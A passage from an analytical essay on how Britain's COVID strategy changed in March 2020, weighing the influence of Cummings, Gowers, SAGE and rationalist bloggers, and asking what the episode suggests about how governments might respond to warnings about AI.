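In the early hours of Saturday 14 March, Cummings asked Gowers to attend SAGE and challenge the modelling, saying he thought there were "maybe 2 weeks" to make the decisions. Gowers had at first found the policy sensible, but he sent back his five pages of arithmetic and pleaded for immediate action. On Sunday Cummings replied that he basically agreed. He wrote that the government could not pursue herd immunity in the crude way the media were discussing, and that "We must avoid NHS collapse at all costs." But he also passed on advice that isolating vulnerable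 people immediately would kill more of them than it saved. Gowers asked to see the reasoning, and on Monday Cummings told him that events had made the question irrelevant.

Gowers's paper is unlikely to have changed the strategy, because the first whiteboard came before it and Cummings replied to it the day after the meeting with Johnson. In his sworn statement, Gowers (2023) says that as far as he knows he had no direct influence on government policy, and that he doesn't know whether Cummings showed the paper to anyone. Cummings already wanted rapid measures but had no scientific training, and Gowers is fairly confident that he was able to reassure him that he was not missing some important counterargument.

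Cummings describes his exchanges with Gowers and Hassabis as very important, and sums up the advice of both as "as much as possible now". On 18 March both men attended a SAGE meeting. Gowers listened by phone, did not feel welcome and hardly spoke, but Hassabis made many of the points Gowers would have made. SAGE advised closing schools that day. The two men probably had little influence on that advice, since SAGE had already put schools on the agenda and Cummings had told Gowers the day before that he expected an announcement. Gowers's impression was that several participants still did not want to lock down as soon as possible. In a later email he suggested asking them what calculation showed that delay was better, and whether it allowed for when the measures would have to end. Nobody had mentioned such a calculation at the meeting.

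The more plausible contribution of Cummings's circle was political. Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdown in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ferguson wanted direction from the top of government, while ministers kept saying they were following the science. Modellers were therefore waiting for a signal from politicians who were waiting for advice, and someone with access to Johnson could break the deadlock. Official notes already listed protecting the NHS as an objective, but Cummings's message on Friday evening suggests he told the prime minister that meeting it might require a full lockdown. He may have done this a day or two before the official advisers, though the emails are too close together to be sure.

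Cummings also brought in people to carry out the new strategy. That weekend he persuaded Tom Shinner, a former official, to come to No 10, and Shinner recruited others from outside government to fill gaps. Cummings thinks Shinner saved many lives. That claim is about how the strategy was carried out, and it could be true no matter who changed the strategy.

Cummings's earlier position is in dispute. On 22 March 2020 The Sunday Times reported that people who heard him speak at a private event in late February had summed up his message as herd immunity, protecting the economy and too bad if some pensioners died. Downing Street called the report a "highly defamatory fabrication". Gowers considers this reputation unfair and says that saving lives was clearly Cummings's top priority. But their correspondence about the virus began on 14 March, so Gowers cannot settle what Cummings thought in February.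 The messages of 12 March are consistent with Cummings being alarmed by the government's slowness but not yet opposed to its plan.

### Public critics and the example of Italy

Ministers noticed their critics. On 12 March, after watching the BBC's *Question Time*, Hancock wrote to colleagues that people were "trying to occupy the political space for more action". He named three politicians, Rory Stewart, Jeremy Hunt and Nicola Sturgeon, and "the lancet guy", the medical journal's editor. In this case at least, the immediate effect of public criticism was that he wanted to defend the old plan more energetically, using China as his example of the expected rebound.

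Behavioural scientists then wrote an open letter on 13 March questioning the idea that people would tire of restrictions and asking to see the evidence. SAGE recorded in its minutes that same day that the evidence was "not strong". Over the weekend more than 200 scientists signed another letter calling for tougher social distancing immediately. They were right, but nobody in the surviving messages and emails quoted here gives a letter as a reason for acting. Politicians can respond to such pressure without writing it down, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the letters had no effect, though it doesn't suggest that they had one.

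The critics could not see the calculations they were disputing, because SAGE did not publish its minutes or papers at the time. On 14 March Vallance told Cummings that the previous day's meeting had supported publishing all the models and papers. The first papers came out on 20 March, after the strategy had changed.

Italy's influence is much easier to trace, and people in every camp were watching events there. After northern Italy adopted intensive measures in late February, Ferguson became convinced that Britain could carry them out too. Italian hospital data helped raise Imperial's estimate of the demand for intensive care. Cummings cited Italy on 13 March, and the next day Ferguson compared its 1,300 deaths with the ten reported in the UK. Italy also changed the common view of what a democracy could do. Vallance says that no government in Europe or North America had contemplated a compulsory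 national lockdown before the pandemic, and that it became an option in Britain as other countries extended their restrictions.

### The official verdicts and the replies

In their October 2021 report, the two parliamentary committees put much of the blame on groupthink. The MPs found that scientists and ministers had agreed with each other too readily and been too slow to learn from East Asia. They saw the gradual approach as a deliberate policy that official scientists proposed and ministers adopted. If they are right, the government had too few people willing to dispute the consensus, and Cummings was right to look for some.

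Hallett is less critical of SAGE. She judges that its consensus method was effective on balance, and accepts Medley's estimate that it delayed advice by two days at most. But one of her witnesses, Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, said that expressing a single view gave policymakers too few options. Another, Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, thought that the dominance of Imperial and the London School had made the advice less robust. Hallett concludes that the modellers were conservative about the measures they examined because ministers had not stated their objectives and red lines.

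The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 23 March all four governments of the UK had "clear and compelling advice" to lock down, and that their own failure to act promptly had put them in that position. According to the BBC, its findings also covered SAGE's caution and Whitty's wait before ending containment. The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* (2025) quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that Cummings and Johnson reinforced a "toxic and chaotic culture" in No 10. Cummings could have behaved that way and still been right on 13 March.

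Cummings dismissed the Inquiry's work as "cover-ups and rewriting of history", the BBC reported. Johnson had told the Inquiry that from 28 February he could see the limits of "following the science", because only elected politicians could take decisions of that kind. Yet his government still used the phrase in public, and Hallett counts some version of it at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April.

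James Phillips, the former No 10 scientist, complains with some justification that the Inquiry left out the outsiders. In her passage on other sources of challenge, Hallett mentions Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who set up their own public version of SAGE, and a meeting Johnson held with dissenting scientists in September 2020, but not Gowers, Hassabis or Marc Warner. However, the Inquiry did take a sworn statement from Gowers, and he gave it little reason to treat him as central to the change of policy.

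Hallett recommends that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts willing to join advisory groups, and update it through open calls for applications. She also wants governments to publish technical advice and expert groups' minutes as early as possible in an emergency. She says the minutes should state how confident the group is, and that advisers should offer ministers a range of options. The UK Government (2026) published its response on 25 March 2026. By the time Hallett reported, the Government Office for Science had already introduced guidance on publishing SAGE's papers from the start of an emergency. Early publication would have let the letter-writers of March 2020 check the models themselves, and an open register might have put someone like Gowers on SAGE before the crisis. Neither would have given him the direct contact with the prime minister's office that Cummings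 provided on the crucial weekend.

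## The claim made for rationalist blogs, and the argument from this case to AI

Cummings credits two bloggers with helping to change his mind, though no bloggers took part in the meetings of March 2020. On 20 March 2021 he thanked Jacob Falkovich on Twitter for a post called "Seeing the Smoke". He wrote that this post, along with one by "ScottA", "helped me and some others in no. 10 realize we were going terribly wrong". Falkovich and Speyer quote the tweet in *Monastery and Throne* and identify "ScottA" as Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex.

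### What the bloggers wrote

*Seeing the Smoke*, which Falkovich published on Putanumonit on 27 February 2020, takes its title from a 1960s psychology experiment. Researchers pumped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. According to a May 2021 UnHerd column, 75 per cent of those sitting alone went to investigate, but 90 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke ignored it too. Falkovich thought people were ignoring the virus in the same way, and he wanted to be the first person in the room to stand up. He told readers to stock up on food and medicine and to decide in advance what would make them change their routines. He had bought a month's supplies himself, put off booking some flights and sold a tenth of his shares.

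He had almost nothing to offer a government. He noted that cases outside China were doubling every five days, but did not discuss hospital capacity, herd immunity or Britain. In his April 2021 reply to Cummings on Putanumonit, he says that at the time he knew of no better policy than "shut everything down including travel and take some time to think this through".

Alexander's post of 2 March, *Coronavirus: Links, Speculation, Open Thread*, was more tentative still. He rated his confidence as "very weak" and asked readers not to let him overrule government agencies. Most of his advice was for households, on things like food, masks and zinc. The passage closest to British policy came from a reader, who calculated that half a million people would die if 40 per cent of the UK caught the virus and it killed 2 per cent of them. The reader added that no elected government could survive letting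 that happen while China contained its epidemic.

Alexander was less sure. He thought China had mostly halted the virus but that it could start spreading again once the country reopened, and he reported that nobody was very optimistic about democracies following China's lead. The British plan rested on much the same two beliefs. Alexander had also passed on criticism of an essay attacking the idea of flattening the curve. In a later Slate Star Codex post he admitted he had been wrong about the essay and favoured a temporary national shutdown. LessWrong's *March Coronavirus Open Thread* credits him with inventing the "Hammer and Dance", a hard shutdown followed by careful reopening, six days before Tomas Pueyo made it famous on 19 March. That would date his idea to about 13 March, the day Cummings photographed the first whiteboard.

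The physicist Steve Hsu gave more direct advice. Cummings told the Inquiry that in late February or the first days of March, Hsu emailed him to say that America was being "stupid" and that the UK should take aggressive action. In *How Dominic Cummings And The Warner Brothers Saved The UK*, Hsu (2021) says he wrote his blog notes of 9 March partly for Cummings and his team. He also says his emails from the time confirm Cummings's account, but he does not quote them. An email urging someone in government to act is more likely to influence policy than a blog post about stocking the larder. But by 9 March Cummings was already hearing similar concerns from someone closer to him. On 7 March Marc Warner texted him that his "spidey sense was tingling" about the plan not to suppress the virus, and Warner later asked whether they and others should start thinking about a plan B.

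Hsu also writes that the official experts were not particularly good at order-of-magnitude estimates. That is unfair to the Imperial team, which had the scale of the problem roughly right a week before his notes.

### What the posts could have changed

The tweet is one man's recollection a year after the event. In his sworn statement of 2023, he gives the posts a smaller part, listing them with Hsu's email and the Twitter feed of the biologist George Church among the things he read or was sent in roughly a week from 25 February. That passage cites no message from the time that mentions either post. He names Gowers and the Warners as the people whose judgement he trusted in the following week.

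Cummings was also worried before he read the posts. Vallance had told him on 6 February that containment in China had probably failed and that the virus would probably spread around the world. From mid-February, officials in No 10 were sharing slides that projected hundreds of thousands of deaths. On 25 February, two days before Falkovich published, Cummings texted colleagues that containment seemed to have failed. The posts therefore did not alert him to the danger or give him his first estimate of its size.

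They may have done what Falkovich wanted and made it easier to act on a fear that others in the room did not seem to share. Cummings recalls that newspapers were mocking "tech bros" for taking the virus seriously, and that he was inclined to side with the tech bros. His small challenges to officials in the days after are consistent with this. On 1 March he told the health department's group that the government would need good answers about why it was not responding as Singapore was. On 3 March he asked why it was telling people to wash their hands but not to stop shaking them, and was told there was a "lack of evidence".

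None of this was yet a new strategy. In the two weeks between Falkovich's post and the first whiteboard, Cummings also saw the NHS's own graphs, followed events in Italy and heard from the Warners. Each of these gave him more to act on than the blogs had. The posts probably made him more receptive, and that could have mattered, but nobody can separate their effect from that of everything else he was hearing.

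### Whether rationalists were early

Some rationalists and their admirers claim more broadly that the community as a whole saw the pandemic coming before others did. Falkovich quotes the writer Byrne Hobart, who argued that rationalists were right about COVID early. Critics within effective altruism, a related movement that tries to do good through careful reasoning, have checked the dates and call the claim a myth.

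| Date in 2020 | Warning |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that experts think a pandemic increasingly likely |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control warns that "disruption to everyday life may be severe"; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | Falkovich's post appears on LessWrong |

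By these dates LessWrong was a few days behind the public health officials who were speaking plainly. Its defenders reply that much of the community's foresight never appeared on the site. Falkovich says that by 2 February several rationalists in Silicon Valley and elsewhere were stocking up and cancelling large gatherings. Others remember wearing masks against official advice. This is probably true of some people, but preparing privately is easier than advising the public, because a government that tells everybody to stock up may cause alarm and empty the shops. Health officials also had reasons to discourage masks that had little to do with whether masks worked, such as keeping enough for hospitals.

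Defenders also argue that if the danger had been obvious, Cummings, who worked at the centre of government, would not have needed a blog to see it. Critics answer that he happened to read rationalist blogs. He probably did not read survivalist forums, so their members could not have changed his mind even if they had said the same thing sooner. His tweet is evidence that he read the blogs, but only weak evidence that they were better than the sources he did not read.

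Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background who was heavily involved in effective altruism, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2020 that he thought many people in the movement had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts. But he judged SAGE's papers to be weeks ahead of the movement's own discussions, and said that those who attacked Britain's mitigation policy were right by accident, like a stopped clock. He dismissed as facile the objection that people would die if hospitals ran out of room. That was too harsh, because the objection was correct and was the main reason the plan failed. His criticism of their method was stronger, since someone who had never considered the risk of a second wave in winter could not have known that suppression was the better choice, even if it was.

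Falkovich claims less credit than his admirers give him. He wrote the post in four hours, doesn't know whether he deserves credit for the lockdown, and a year later was still not confident that locking down in March 2020 had been good for the UK. He also admits that he spent much of March reading about hydroxychloroquine, which was mostly a waste of time. In December 2020 he correctly expected a new variant to cause trouble but underrated the vaccines, and some readers followed him into an options trade that lost all the money they put in.

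### The track-record argument

People connected COVID with AI from the beginning. In his post of 2 March, Alexander complained about articles telling Americans not to worry because the virus was not yet common in the US. He compared their writers to people who dismiss worries about superintelligent AI because no AI is superintelligent yet, and both to a driver heading for a cliff who says the car is still on level ground. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Falkovich's post called the pandemic "partly a test run" for a genuine existential risk.

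This led to the argument that people who were right about COVID deserve a hearing on AI. That is a modest request, and someone who noticed exponential growth when others ignored it may well do so again. But a good record on COVID is only slight evidence of good judgment about AI, because the two subjects demand different skills. By late February 2020 anyone could look up the number of cases and the death rate in Wuhan, whereas judging whether a future AI system will escape human control means reasoning about something that has not happened, with no comparable data to extrapolate from.

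A track record on AI itself is much more relevant. Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) makes the track-record argument and mentions COVID only to show how unprepared businesses were for sudden change. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, wrote that effective altruists were wasting their time on a technology that did not exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. He points out that Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for AI in 2025 were very accurate, and that they erred mostly by expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 also looked too low, since spending was on course for $650–700 billion.

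Matthews works for a funder that has long supported this community, and the people he remembers from 2015 are the ones who became influential. Even so, his evidence is far stronger than anything from March 2020, because it consists of dated, checkable predictions about AI. It shows that the community foresaw how fast AI would advance. Matthews acknowledges that its members still disagree about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do.

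### Waiting for AI's March 2020

Another argument is that governments may move as fast on AI as Britain did on COVID, when it dropped its strategy in a few days once the danger was plain. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to February 2020 in a February 2026 essay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had explored the idea at greater length in Patel (2024), *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, a talk at the Manifest forecasting conference. He found it plausible that opinion could turn within about three weeks, as it did when every chief executive and world leader understood that COVID was the main thing happening.

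Patel raised several objections himself. The pandemic disrupted ordinary people's lives from the first day of lockdown, but AI may not do so at first. A country may also gain a great deal by being first to build a very powerful AI, whereas it gains nothing by letting Ebola spread. A member of his audience suggested that companies could release systems gradually so that no single step provokes a reaction. Another, who had been an emergency doctor in New York at the peak, said that people there kept ignoring the rules even though everyone knew somebody who had died.

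Patel also doubted that governments make good decisions when they recognise a threat late. American regulators botched and blocked coronavirus tests early in 2020, which left the country with fewer options by March. The vaccine programme went well partly because economists had worked out in 2004 how a government could guarantee to buy vaccines before anyone had developed them. On this view, the useful work on AI has to happen before governments become alarmed, because when they are in a hurry they use whatever plans already exist.

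Cummings, the main witness to the March 2020 reversal, draws a gloomier lesson from it and does not regard it as a sign that the system works. In a conversation at New College, Oxford, in November 2024, which City Journal published, he said that Western bureaucracies had failed on COVID in very similar ways. He argued that even afterwards they had not brought gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, under control. He considers that problem almost trivially simple next to AI, and finds it "practically impossible" to imagine the same institutions coping with AI. He also says that one of the first papers given to Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2024 was an order to disband the data science team Cummings had built in No 10. In a December 2025 interview quoted by UnHerd (2025), he called the later lockdowns unnecessary and blamed the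 government for learning too slowly.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Cummings could text Johnson directly. In Britain in late 2026, people worried about AI hardly need someone with that access, because the prime minister is making their argument himself. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports Andy Burnham telling MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control of AI systems. The government's own specialists at the AI Security Institute share his concern. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This resembles the weekend of 14 March 2020, when the official scientists were moving in the same direction as the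 outsiders.

In Washington, access is more contested. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and set out proposals for legislation in November. Hassabis, one of the people Cummings had consulted in 2020, supported the September call. But Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Nobody could make that complaint about Gowers in March 2020, because he had no commercial interest. Company leaders have expertise, but a sceptical official can point to their commercial interest instead of engaging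 with their argument.

Ministers in 2020 could also see the harm on television. Cummings remembers pointing from Johnson's office, around 9 March, at pictures of an Italian hospital and saying that "everyone can see these". A ward in Lombardy showed fairly accurately what a ward in London would be like a few weeks later. AI is already doing damage too. Burnham told MPs there was evidence that it had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. But an attack like that doesn't show what losing control of AI would be like.

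The doubling time of infections mattered because a few multiplications turned it into how many hospital beds would be needed and when. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems are improving, which is rapidly, but they have no agreed way to convert a test score into an amount of harm. Patel notes that people can disagree about the death rate of Ebola without differing by orders of magnitude, while estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI vary enormously.

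Lockdown was a crude remedy, but Italy and China were already using it. Amodei's plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Governments could adopt some of this quickly, since inspections and risk assessments are familiar from other industries. But they cannot look to another country, as Britain could look to Italy, to see how a compulsory wait between models would work. The signatories of the July letter also asked for help with tools for slowing development, which suggests those tools are not ready.

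Johnson could close Britain's pubs without other countries' agreement. Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027 because Britain cannot slow the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest AI systems. The US government could restrain its own companies, but it would worry about China. A British prime minister who became as alarmed about AI as Johnson did about COVID on 14 March could not issue an order equivalent to the lockdown of 23 March.

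### The warnings nobody counts

Both arguments start from a case in which the outsiders turned out to be right. To decide how much weight to give a group's warning, a minister needs to know how often the group warns of real dangers and how often it raises false alarms. March 2020 is evidence only about how often it warns of real dangers. Suppose a group warns of every real danger but also raises the alarm in half the cases where there is none. Its warning would double the odds that a danger is real, which would raise a 5% probability to about 10%.

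People seldom count other cases in which outsiders tried to influence policy. Johnson also met dissenting scientists in September 2020, some of whom argued against another national lockdown, but hardly anyone cites that meeting as proof that prime ministers should listen to outsiders. Outsiders who were right but got no hearing are even harder to count, because government files contain no record of them.

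Patel described the problem in terms of a learning rate, the setting that determines how strongly new information changes a machine. He said a political system that responds readily to early warnings will also respond to cranks. But he wondered whether tolerating many odd ideas might still be better than muddling through, because one of the odd people may have a sensible plan.

Scoring forecasts would help to show which advisers are reliable. Falkovich recommends that anyone in power who hires a rationalist adviser should do so secretly and pay according to the accuracy of the adviser's predictions. Cummings wants officials' forecasts to be formally recorded too, as percentages. He says that on 2 March 2020 Whitty and Vallance put the chance of the reasonable worst case at about 20 per cent, and that they gave a figure only because he kept asking. Eleven days later, they thought it was the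 most likely scenario.
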